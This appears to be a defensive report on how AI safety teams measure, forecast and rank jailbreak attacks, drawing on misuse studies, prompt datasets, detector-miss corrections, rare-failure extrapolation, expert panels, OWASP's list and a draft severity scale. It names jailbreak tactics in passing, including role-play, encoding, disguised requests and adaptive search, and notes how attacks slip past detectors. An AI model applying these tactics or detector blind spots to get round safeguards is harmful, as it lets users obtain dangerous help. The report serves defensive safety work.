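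Guru and colleagues counted what people wanted from the model rather than how they got past its refusals. They sorted 13,873 observations using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack methods maintained by the non-profit MITRE. In 69% of the 832 accounts, people sought help developing attack capabilities, mostly malware. "Obfuscated files or information" appeared in 64.7% of accounts, and some form of "defense evasion" in 84.4%. Those two categories refer to hiding malware from a victim's security software, so the figures don't measure the prevalence of encoding attacks or jailbreaks. Guru and colleagues also selected the accounts from a larger number of bans, because they needed accounts with enough detail to classify.

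### Public collections of prompts

In *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere looked for the jailbreaks that ordinary users try. They used two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, whose users had no instructions to attack the models. They took the single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and ran each prompt through Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training. They kept the prompts that drew a harmful answer, about 16,850.

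The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and wrote down 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through the whole set, marking those tactics and describing any new ones. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, about six per prompt, which the researchers grouped by meaning into 5,688 clusters. Earlier research hadn't systematically documented some of these tactics, such as opening with a content warning, blaming the model for not complying, or presenting the harmful request as a joke. Samples from three public sets of safety-training data averaged only about two tactics per prompt, so the public training data of the time was much less adversarial than what some users were sending.

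The collection is an incomplete measure of prevalence, though. It leaves out longer conversations, so it contains no attacks that escalate gradually. The moderation tool is more likely to miss well-disguised prompts, although the researchers partly made up for this by including conversations in which it flagged only the reply. Keeping only prompts that worked on Tulu2-7B also excludes attacks that a small model can't follow.

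Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, measured how often newer models answer a plain harmful request but give no harmful answer to its disguised version. This happened in 20.3% of cases for five open-weight models, most of them with 6 to 8 billion parameters, and in 4.2% for six models available through an online interface. Some of the models couldn't decode the disguised request. The WildTeaming filter probably discarded encoding attacks for the same reason, even though a stronger model might have understood them.

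The two sources also produced rather different lists. LMSYS-Chat-1M yielded 2,526 clusters and WildChat 3,903, but together they yielded 5,688. If the merging worked the same way each time, only about 740 clusters appeared in both. Either the two groups of users behaved differently, or many clusters were one-off descriptions that GPT-4 would have worded differently on another run. In both cases, applying one service's ranking to another would be risky, especially now that the conversations are more than two years old.

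JailbreakDB, which Hong and colleagues compiled, is much larger, with 445,752 prompts labelled as jailbreaks from 48 sources and 1,094,122 harmless ones from 14 sources. Each entry has five fields: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the user's prompt, whether the entry is a jailbreak, its source, and whether it uses a tactic.

That last field is only a yes or no and doesn't identify the tactic, so a team would have to relabel the prompts before it could count attack families. A "no" marks a harmful request with no disguise, so some of the 445,752 prompts aren't jailbreaks in the usual sense. The source field may name a dataset, a larger compilation or an attack method. Even with perfect labels, the counts would mainly reflect how many prompts researchers chose to generate with each method, since a program can turn one method into 50,000 prompts overnight.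 Teams can find good training and test examples in JailbreakDB, but it is poorly suited to estimating how common each attack is.

### Research papers, competitions and bounties

Research papers have a similar bias toward whatever gets published. For their survey, Zhou and colleagues required a clear procedure, full details of the models and quantitative tests, and left out minor variations on earlier work. These rules make sense for a survey, but they exclude the slightly edited role-play prompt that thousands of people may be copying. The automated attack GCG appears in hundreds of papers, but it needs access to a model's internals, which most chatbot users don't have.

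Competitions can produce a lot of data quickly. Zhou and colleagues mention a 2023 competition with more than 600,000 prompts, which its organisers sorted into 29 techniques. But the participants were trying to win under a particular set of rules, and someone who earns points for making a model print a fixed phrase has no reason to use the methods of someone who wants working malware.

A further problem with bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report weaknesses, is that they usually pay only for successful attacks. Many also pay only the first person to report a given weakness, so a technique that 500 people found may produce one report, the same as a technique that one person found. A bounty can give a team early warning of a new attack, but the number of reports is almost no guide to how widely the attack is used.

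### Correcting for attempts the detector misses

Raw counts from logs overrepresent the attack families that the team already knows how to find. A famous role-play prompt may match a stored copy word for word, while a harmful question inside a research proposal is harder to detect because it resembles a legitimate proposal. If a detector flags *n* attempts from a family and catches a share *d* of all such attempts, the real number is about *n*/*d*.

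In a hypothetical month, a detector flags 900 attempts from family A and 100 from family B. It catches 90% of A but only 30% of B. The real numbers are then about 1,000 and 333, and B makes up 25% of the attempts instead of the 10% in the raw count. The result is sensitive to the detection rate for B:

| Detection rate for B | Estimated attempts from B | B's share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 50% |
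| 20% | 500 | 33% |
| 30% | 333 | 25% |
| 50% | 200 | 17% |
| 90% | 111 | 10% |

The easiest way to measure a detection rate is to add known attacks from each family to the traffic and count how many the detector flags. The measured rate will probably be too high, because people may be using versions the team has never seen.

Reviewers can instead read a random sample of the requests the detector didn't flag, but jailbreak attempts are rare. If the service in this example received a million requests that month, a sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would contain about three missed attempts. The team would do better to take most of its sample from requests the detector scored as slightly suspicious and weight the results to match the full traffic.

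Another option is to compare two detectors. Suppose a second detector that reads the model's outputs finds 60 attempts from family B, and the first flagged 18 of those. The first detector's estimated detection rate for B is then 18/60, or 30%. This works only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to catch the obvious attempts, the real rate is below 30% and B is even more common than the correction suggests.

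Correcting for false alarms lowers the estimate. If only 60 of the 100 flags for family B are real attempts, the estimate falls to 60/0.3 = 200, or 17% of all attempts.

Detection rates also change over time, which can create a false trend. If a better detector raises the rate for B from 30% to 60%, the number of flags doubles even if people use B just as often as before. In Guru and colleagues' data, the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year they studied to 56.1% in the second, and they say that improved detection may explain part of the increase. A team that still has the old traffic can avoid this problem by running the new detector on both periods.

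### Turning prevalence into a forecast

Safety training takes time, so a team needs to forecast which attacks will be common while the model is in use, rather than measure only which are common today. If a team collects its training examples in January, releases the model in April and replaces it in October, then in January it needs a forecast for April to September. This is harder than forecasting attacks for February.

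The forecast should answer a question that someone can settle later, with a date, a threshold and a resolution rule. An example is "Will encoding attacks make up at least 20% of jailbreak attempts on this service between 1 April and 30 September 2027?" Without a resolution rule, two forecasters who disagreed could both claim to have been right. The rule has to specify the taxonomy, whether to count attempts or accounts, which detection rates to use, and who will label the sample. It also has to specify where to count prompts that combine techniques, because that choice alone can more than double an attack family's share.

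A good starting point is the base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. Suppose the team has 40 records of a family that was below 20% at the start of a six-month period, and in 6 of them the family had passed 20% by the end. The base rate is 15%. The team can forecast a higher probability if somebody has just released a tool that makes encoding easy, or a lower one if the family is still at 2%. It shouldn't put too much weight on the 40 records, since many of them will involve the same few families and events.

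When records are scarce, the simplest forecast is that nothing will change. That forecast would have worked fairly well for the misuse that Guru and colleagues tracked. The most common techniques and their frequencies changed little over the year, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Some frequencies did shift. For example, requests to develop attack capabilities fell by 12%, and attempts to discover accounts on a target system rose by 8.9%. Developers can't remove the demand for malware, but they can make a jailbreak method stop working, so jailbreak methods are likely to be less stable.

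Once the period is over, the team can grade its forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, which is easy to beat. If 2 out of 10 events happen, answering 20% every time scores 0.16 without any knowledge of the individual attack families. The team should compare its forecasts with a baseline like this, and it can do the same for a pooled forecast from several experts.

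The Brier score barely separates good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. If an attack family has a 3% chance of appearing, a forecaster who gives 3% can expect a score of 0.0291, and one who gives 0% can expect 0.0300. The team would need a very large number of such questions to tell the two forecasters apart, and a rare family might do the most damage.

### Estimating the chance of a new family

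None of this helps with a family that the team has never seen, because the detector has flagged no attempts and there are no records to calculate a base rate from. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough chance that the next report will belong to a new family. To calculate it, the team divides the number of families that appear exactly once in its reports by the total number of reports. If 12 families appear exactly once in 400 reports, the chance is about 12/400, or 3%.

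This works because each report can be treated as if it arrived after the other 399. It would have been a surprise only if its family appeared nowhere else in the pile, which is true of 12 of the 400 reports. The next report should be a surprise about as often, as long as it comes from the same source as the others.

If each report has a 3% chance of coming from an unseen family, the chance that at least one of the next 100 does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. A team in this position should therefore keep some time and money for new families.

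The estimate depends heavily on how the team defines families. If its labellers split the same attacks more finely and 30 families appear exactly once, the figure rises to 7.5%. Counting each of GCG's many names as a separate family would also raise it. The estimate also depends on where the reports come from. In a bounty programme that rejects duplicates, every family appears exactly once, so the formula gives a 100% chance that the next report will be new. Twelve is also a small number, so even with good data the real chance could easily be 2% or 5%.

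The Good–Turing estimate doesn't predict what the new family will be or whether it will work. Some apparently new families may be new combinations of known techniques.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A team may also miss an attack because its test was too small. It might test 1,000 prompts from a family of attacks when attackers will send a million, and the most effective prompt in a million is likely to be much more effective than the most effective in a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

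Jones and colleagues' method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times may work on the thousandth. They call the chance that a prompt produces the prohibited behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. A team that measures this probability, rather than recording one success or failure, can learn even from prompts that appear to have failed.

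The researchers then look at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Let *pₙ* be the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. They convert it into a score, *ψₙ* = −log(−log *pₙ*). Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, suggest that for large *n* the points should fall close to a straight line:

log(1/*n*) = *aψₙ* + *b*

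They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

A hypothetical family shows what this implies. Suppose that one prompt in 100 works at least 0.01% of the time (10⁻⁴), and one in 1,000 works at least 0.1% of the time (10⁻³). The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a straight line, it falls by a quarter again with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

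| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance that the most effective prompt works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% |

The team needs to forecast how often attackers will use each attack family before it can know which row to use. Suppose two families look identical in the test, but attackers will use one a million times and the other 10,000 times. The most effective prompt in the more common family will work about ten times as often as the most effective prompt in the other.

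To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions about each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the results for much larger samples, and compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the data. In most of the tests, they saved computing power by measuring the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword. The table converts their average errors into the factor by which a typical forecast was too high or too low.

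| What they forecast | Typical error, their method | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger sample | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of requests above a chosen elicitation probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test requests | 20-fold | 320-fold |

The forecasts were more useful than an average error of 50-fold suggests, because the probabilities ranged over many orders of magnitude and 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten. Some of the others must have missed by much more than 50-fold. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. For a safety team, underestimates are worse than overestimates because they give false reassurance.

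In a smaller experiment that was closer to real jailbreaking, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term from the instructions. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, and 75% of forecasts were right about whether any request would work more than half the time.

They also used the method to decide whether to spend a testing budget on many attacks written by a cheap model or fewer written by a better, more expensive one. Following the forecasts gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Choosing which of two attack families to worry about is a similar problem, so a team might expect the method to catch large differences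 and miss many small ones.

The largest samples had only about 1,000 times as many requests as the smallest tests. Jones and colleagues think the line can be extended to the billions of requests that a public service receives, but they couldn't afford to test that many. The forecast is also sensitive to which prompts were in the test, because the line is fitted to only ten points. A team can repeat the calculation with several random samples to see how much the forecast changes.

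### When attackers respond to the defence

Good–Turing and the method of Jones and colleagues both assume that future attempts will resemble past ones. This is reasonable when people copy prompts from a list, but much less so once a defence has blocked a popular family of attacks and the people who used it are looking for a replacement.

In the Good–Turing example, the next report had a 3% chance of being from a new family. Suppose that after the new model's release, 30% of reports come from people looking for a replacement, and a fifth of those reports are of a family the team has never seen. If the chance for all other reports is still 3%, the overall chance is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 3%, or about 8%, but the estimate from the 400 old reports is still 3%.

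Extrapolating from small tests can fail more badly when attackers learn from each reply. In the hypothetical family above, someone sending prompts at random would need about 100,000 to find one that works 2% of the time. The successful adaptive searches by Nasr and colleagues typically needed about a hundred queries or fewer. Jones and colleagues say they studied only non-adaptive attackers and didn't test what happens when the kinds of prompts change.

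They also point out that searching for the worst prompt can turn up a failure so unusual that no ordinary user would run into it, or miss a common one because the search was in the wrong place. A team can use extrapolation for the traffic it expects from people who copy prompts and adaptive search for people who keep trying, and weight the two by its estimate of how many attackers adapt.

Forecasts of prevalence can also change the outcome they predict. Suppose a team predicts that the share of encoding attacks will pass 20%, then trains the model against them. If that drives people to other methods, the share may stay at 10%, and the forecast gets a bad Brier score because the team acted on it. The team can avoid this by making a separate forecast for each training plan it is considering, such as "if we add encoding examples" and "if we don't", but it can only score the forecast for the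 plan it carries out.

Measuring more often reduces the damage. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability on live traffic, which would show when a model is getting closer to a failure and let the team refit the line as attackers change. The reseller in Anthropic's report returned within days of being banned, so a team that updates its prevalence figures only when it retrains could be using data that is months old.

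## Getting a priority list from experts

A safety team can't answer every question in its plan from its logs. When a developer adds voice input to a chatbot, the service has no record of spoken jailbreaks, and nobody knows how closely they will resemble typed ones. In other cases the data will arrive only after the team has had to choose its training examples. Logs also leave out some facts, such as how many hours an attacker would spend looking for a replacement after a defence blocked a favourite prompt.

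The team then has to ask experts. *Expert Elicitation*, an article on formal methods for doing this, reserves those methods for problems that existing data and models can't settle. The lack of data also makes the experts' answers hard to check.

The quickest method is to hold a meeting and ask the experts to rank the attacks, but the first or most senior person to speak can pull everyone else's answers toward their own. Three procedures from other fields reduce this problem in different ways.

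### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a typical study. The experts read a briefing on the problem, the evidence and the exact quantities to estimate. Each expert then works alone and submits estimates with written reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary, including the reasoning behind the outlying answers. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle or the planned number of rounds is complete.

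Because the answers are anonymous, a junior engineer can contradict a famous researcher without embarrassment. The main drawback is time. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round study typically takes three to four months, which is at least half of each cycle for a team that retrains its model every six months. They also say experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

The IDEA protocol keeps the private estimates but lets the experts talk. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, sets out the steps:

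1. The organisers recruit a diverse group.
2. Each expert investigates the problem alone and gives a private, anonymous first estimate.
3. The organisers combine the estimates and show each expert how theirs compares.
4. The group discusses the differences with a facilitator.
5. Each expert gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these.

The experts discuss the question to bring out evidence and to catch cases where two of them understood it differently. They don't have to agree at the end.

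For an IDEA question, each expert usually gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. Suppose an expert thinks that between 5% and 25% of attempts will use encoding, with a best guess of 10% and 60% confidence. To compare this with other experts' 80% ranges, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 80/60, which gives a new range of about 3% to 30%.

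Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) suggests that conservation projects had made little use of earlier protocols because they could rarely pay for face-to-face sessions or a trained facilitator. IDEA can run remotely. In the trial in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef made estimates about 14 future events there. The researchers randomly assigned them to eight groups and assessed the estimates once the events had happened. A safety team could similarly include a few questions whose answers it will be able to check against its own logs within weeks.

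Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers, called seed or calibration questions. For a jailbreak panel, a seed question might ask for the ASR of role-play prompts on last year's model, or how far that rate fell after a past round of training. The team has the answers in its records, and the experts estimate them. For each quantity, an expert usually gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, so there should be a 90% chance that the true value lies between the outer two.

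With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true value fall below the 5th percentile, nine between there and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above it. The calibration score is roughly the chance that such an expert would stray at least this far from the expected pattern by luck:

calibration = Pr(χ²₃ > 2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*))

Here *N* is the number of seed questions, *sᵢ* is the share of true values that fell in each of the four ranges, and *pᵢ* is the expected share (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard way to measure how far counts differ from expected counts. An expert with counts of 2, 9, 8 and 1 scores about 0.83, while an overconfident expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores about 0.006.

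An expert could still be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the Classical Model also has an information score that rewards narrow ones. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the two scores combine into an overall score that determines the expert's weight. Cooke and Goossens, who reviewed 45 expert panels that used the model, note that seed questions can also test the combined answer as well as the individual experts.

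Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding, and much of the work is finding enough good seeds. Suppose an expert's "90%" ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. With three seeds, this expert has a 22% chance of looking excellent because all three true answers fall inside the ranges, but with 20 seeds, the chance that at least 18 do is only 0.4%.

### Whom to ask, and about what

No single specialist knows everything that goes into a priority list. Threat analysts follow banned accounts and the forums where people trade prompts. Red-teamers know how much work an attack takes. A virologist or malware analyst can judge whether the model's answer would help anyone, and the engineers who train the model have seen how it responded to earlier training data. The team should therefore ask for each quantity separately:

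| Quantity | Example question | Who is likely to know most |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | What share of attempts from April to September will use encoding if we train against it? | Threat analysts |
| Harm | How much time would a successful answer save someone trying to write malware? | Domain specialists |
| Cost to the attacker | How many hours would a person with basic skills need to find a prompt that works? | Red-teamers |
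| Response to training | How many percentage points would 5,000 examples take off this family's ASR? | Training engineers |

The prevalence question specifies a training plan because attackers may change their methods in response to it. Estimates of how much effort an attack takes should be less affected than prevalence estimates when the defence changes, and the team can use them to predict which attacks people would switch to. The panel can use published severity scales to rate harm in a common unit.

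A single priority score from 1 to 10 can hide disagreements that separate estimates of prevalence and harm would show. Suppose two experts both give encoding attacks a 7. One expects them to make up 40% of attempts and do one unit of harm per success, while the other expects 4% of attempts and ten units of harm. If both assume the same ASR, prevalence times harm is 0.4 for each, so their scores match even though their estimates of prevalence and harm each differ tenfold. With separate estimates, the team could settle the disagreement about prevalence by checking its logs and ask a domain specialist to help with the one about harm.

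Asking about prevalence and harm separately can introduce its own error. Averaging the two experts' answers gives a prevalence of 22% and a harm of 5.5 units, which multiply to 1.21, about three times the product of either expert's own answers. When the same people answer both questions, the team should also multiply each person's answers before averaging.

Private first estimates keep experts from anchoring on each other, but they don't remove biases that experts share from reading the same papers. A panel might rank the automated attack GCG near the top just because it is so well known. The team can describe some attacks without naming them, for instance as "a search that needs access to the model's internals", so that experts have to think about who has that access. The team can also start the briefing with prevalence figures from the logs, corrected for attempts the detector missed, and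 have experts explain any departure from them.

### Combining the answers

In a hypothetical panel, a threat analyst, a training engineer and a red-teamer estimate the chance that encoding attacks will make up at least 20% of attempts over the next six months. They answer 5%, 20% and 60%. Their scores on seed questions give them weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Rule | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| Mean | 28% |
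| Median | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% |
| Mean with performance weights | 16.5% |

For the third rule, the team converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. The cube root of their product is 0.27, which corresponds to a probability of 21%. This rule is sensitive to answers near zero. If the analyst had said 0.5% instead of 5%, the mean would fall only from 28% to 27% and the median would stay at 20%, but the geometric mean of odds would drop to 11%. An answer of exactly 0% would make the result zero.

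If the team plans to collect encoding examples whenever the chance exceeds 25%, it will collect them under the first rule but not the other three. It should choose the rule before it sees the answers, so that nobody can pick the rule that supports a plan they already preferred. Over many questions, the team can compare the rules by their Brier scores.

The weighted figure is the lowest because the red-teamer has little weight. That is reasonable if the seed questions tested the same kind of knowledge the forecast requires. If they were all about last year's logs, they favored the analyst, whose advantage may be of little use in the forecast when a new tool is about to change what people do.

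Finding out why the answers differ is usually more useful than choosing the perfect average. The red-teamer may know somebody is about to release a tool that makes encoding easy, while the analyst assumes nobody will. After a discussion, they might agree that the chance is 60% with the tool and 5% without it. If the chance of a release is 30%, the overall estimate is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5%, or 21.5%. This is close to two of the pooled estimates, but the team now knows to watch for the tool's release.

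Combining experts' ranges takes more care. Suppose one expert's 90% range for the share of encoding attacks is 1% to 3% and another's is 40% to 60%. Averaging the ends gives 20.5% to 31.5%, a fairly narrow range of values that both experts think unlikely. Averaging the two probability distributions gives a range from just over 1% to just under 60%, with most of the probability near the two ends. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) warn against averaging percentiles, as the first method does, and found that the resulting prediction error is greater when all experts have equal weight.

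### A Delphi study of 272 experts

The same method has been used with a much larger panel, though little of the result may carry over to jailbreaks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. There were 24 risks, such as fraud, false information, and weapons and cyberattacks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. After each round, they saw the spread of answers and other people's anonymous reasons, and could change their own ratings.

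To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new safety measures, the panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

The experts also rated how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus on these ratings when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% matched the median exactly. Vulnerability ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" met this standard 81% of the time, compared with 14% for "moderately vulnerable". Part of that gap probably comes from the scale, because "extremely vulnerable" is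 the top score of 5. A median of 5 means that about half the experts or more chose 5, so reaching 60% doesn't take much more agreement.

The experts gave probability distributions for severity instead of single ratings, so the researchers applied no consensus rule to it. The severity ranking therefore averages the experts' opinions and doesn't show that they agreed. Its top three risks had the same mean score, 3.49 out of 5, and the fifth had 3.44. The experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe.

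When everyone on the panel chose their top three concerns, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity. The two rankings came from different groups, since experts could name concerns outside their own specialism, but the gap is still a reason not to treat a general sense of priority as an estimate of harm.

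Dropouts may also explain some of the agreement, as in any Delphi study. Fifty-eight people didn't finish all three rounds, and if people with unusual views were more likely to leave, those who stayed would agree more than the original panel did. Saeri and colleagues caution that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that their panel had no track record as forecasters. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

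A safety team could use the results to decide which harmful subjects need the most protection, but not to choose between role-play and encoding, because either method could disguise a request in many of the 24 areas. The category "weapons and cyberattacks" ranges from national weapons programmes to one person misusing an ordinary chatbot. The study also didn't cover how easy each risk would be to reduce, which is the equivalent of how much training would help against an attack.

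### Replacing the panel with language models

A team that can't wait three months might ask language models instead of people. Lorenz and Fritz tested this by giving five copies of a model different expert roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. Another copy, the facilitator, summarised the anonymous answers between rounds. The final estimate was the mean of the panel's last answers.

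The researchers first tested the method on known results: the success rates of various AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, which include tasks such as finding or exploiting software flaws. They hid one success rate at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining results and descriptions of the agents. In the February 2026 version of the study, the correlation between estimates and true rates was 0.87 to 0.95, depending on the benchmark and on whether GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 supplied the panel. On one benchmark, using the average for each type of task as the estimate gave a correlation of 0.79.

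These results are good, but the problem was fairly easy. A high correlation means that the panel put the agents in roughly the right order and spacing. It doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low overall, so a panel that guessed exactly 20 points too high every time would have a perfect correlation. The estimates also depended heavily on familiar information. On Cybench, the correlation was near zero or negative when the researchers removed the names and descriptions, and rose above 0.85 when they restored them, mostly because the panel then knew which agent it was judging. A new attack family has no well-known name and no similar results to compare it with.

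Lorenz and Fritz also compared the models' estimates with those of human panels on a set of questions about cyberattack risk. GPT-5.1 differed from one panel by an average of 5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1 differed from the same panel by 12.8. Two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. In a second comparison, added in a later version, the models came close to the human experts on probabilities but differed on the counts needed to forecast prevalence, such as the number of attackers and how often each one tries.

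Shared blind spots are a bigger problem with five copies of one model than with five people. In the first round of that comparison, different roles on the same model gave answers only 2.4 percentage points apart on average, and 0.5 points apart after the facilitator's summary. The same role on two different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after it. Five roles on one model therefore provide close to a single opinion, and their narrow final spread is a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the differences between models instead.

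One unclear question misled most members of each model's panel. The briefing for a question about ransomware said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. In each panel, four of the five members multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000 instead of the full $550,000. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. An unclear question about jailbreaks could mislead a whole panel in the same way, but a team can find the ambiguity by reading the models' reasoning and rerun the question in minutes. For now, the safest use of the method is probably to test questions on models before sending them to human experts.

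Human panels converge too. Lorenz and Fritz found that the human experts in the second comparison moved toward the panel's average between rounds, but rarely gave the average as a reason. Some may have learned from the others' arguments, and some may just have disliked standing out. A team that keeps the first-round answers can ask anyone who moved far what changed their mind.

Lorenz and Fritz say their tests are only a partial validation, because the most important quantities have no known answers to compare with. The tests did not cover how well the models predict which jailbreaks people will use, or how a model will respond to training against them. Language models have also learned from the same papers and forum posts as the experts, so like the experts, they may overrate famous attacks.

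### Checking a vote against incidents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes the best-known priority list in the field, which names the ten most serious security risks for applications built on language models. For the first edition, OWASP gathered nearly 500 experts, who spent a month proposing threats and wrote up 43 of them. Several rounds of voting cut these to ten, and smaller teams then examined each entry and put it out for public review.

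Before a vote, the organisers have to decide which proposals describe the same risk. In a newsletter about work on the second edition, OWASP (2024) described two candidates that concerned leaks of the system prompt and two that concerned autonomous agents. The schedule included a stage for merging and cutting entries before the vote on their final order. Without that stage, a risk listed under two names could split its supporters' votes and finish below a less popular one. Similarly, a jailbreak family's rank can depend on which family a team counts combined prompts under.

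OWASP (2026) checked the experts' judgement against records of real incidents for its latest list, published in August. The security company ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The experts' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because the project's leaders worried that one unusual year of data might otherwise outweigh the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

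The practitioners' ranking and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which was near the bottom of the first and near the top of the second, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). It rose from ninth to seventh on the list. The practitioners seem to have shared a blind spot, and adding more voters with similar jobs probably wouldn't have revealed it. Security specialists may see a false answer as a quality problem, even when another program acts on it. A safety team's panel could likewise overlook attacks in languages that none of its members speak. It can help to bring in outsiders and to check whether the attacks red-teamers pick reveal more than attacks chosen at random.

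Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten if risks were ranked by incidents alone. OWASP says the count is low because teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners were overrating the risk or if victims seldom reported attacks. Invicti therefore goes too far in concluding that low counts mean the defences are working.

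OWASP's list has the same limitation for jailbreaks as the Delphi study. Its definition of prompt injection, as Infosecurity Magazine gives it, includes inputs from an application's own users, so nearly every jailbreak family would fall under that one entry. But recording the vote and the data separately would work well for families too, and a developer can investigate disagreements between the two better than OWASP can, because the developer's logs include failed attempts. If the panel ranks a family highly and the logs show many attempts but few successes, the defences may well be holding. If the logs show few attempts as well as few successes, and the detector catches most attempts, the panel is either remembering an attack people have stopped using or expecting one that hasn't started yet, and the experts' written reasons should show which.

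## Scoring how much harm a jailbreak could do

In a count of successful jailbreaks, a recipe from a library book has the same weight as help with an attack that only a few experts could carry out. In a hypothetical month, role-play prompts succeed 2,000 times on a service, each time giving the user something a search engine would have found in minutes. A rarer technique succeeds twice, each time giving someone with basic skills a working cyberattack they couldn't have made otherwise. If each role-play success does 0.001 units of harm and each success of the rarer technique does 100, the role-play prompts do 2 units of harm that month and the rarer technique does 200.

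The two techniques differ in their capability gain, also called uplift, which is what a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. To measure it, a team has to compare what the attacker could do with and without the jailbreak. An alarming answer may provide no capability gain, while a dull list of line numbers may provide a lot if each line contains a software flaw that nobody else has found.

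### Anthropic's draft scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. Its levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far one successful use takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
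- *Breadth* is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill an attacker who already knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

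The first axis, capability gain, concerns skill at hacking. It is easy to confuse with the third, ease of weaponization, which concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak might help an expert hacker a great deal but work only for someone who has spent months learning how the model responds.

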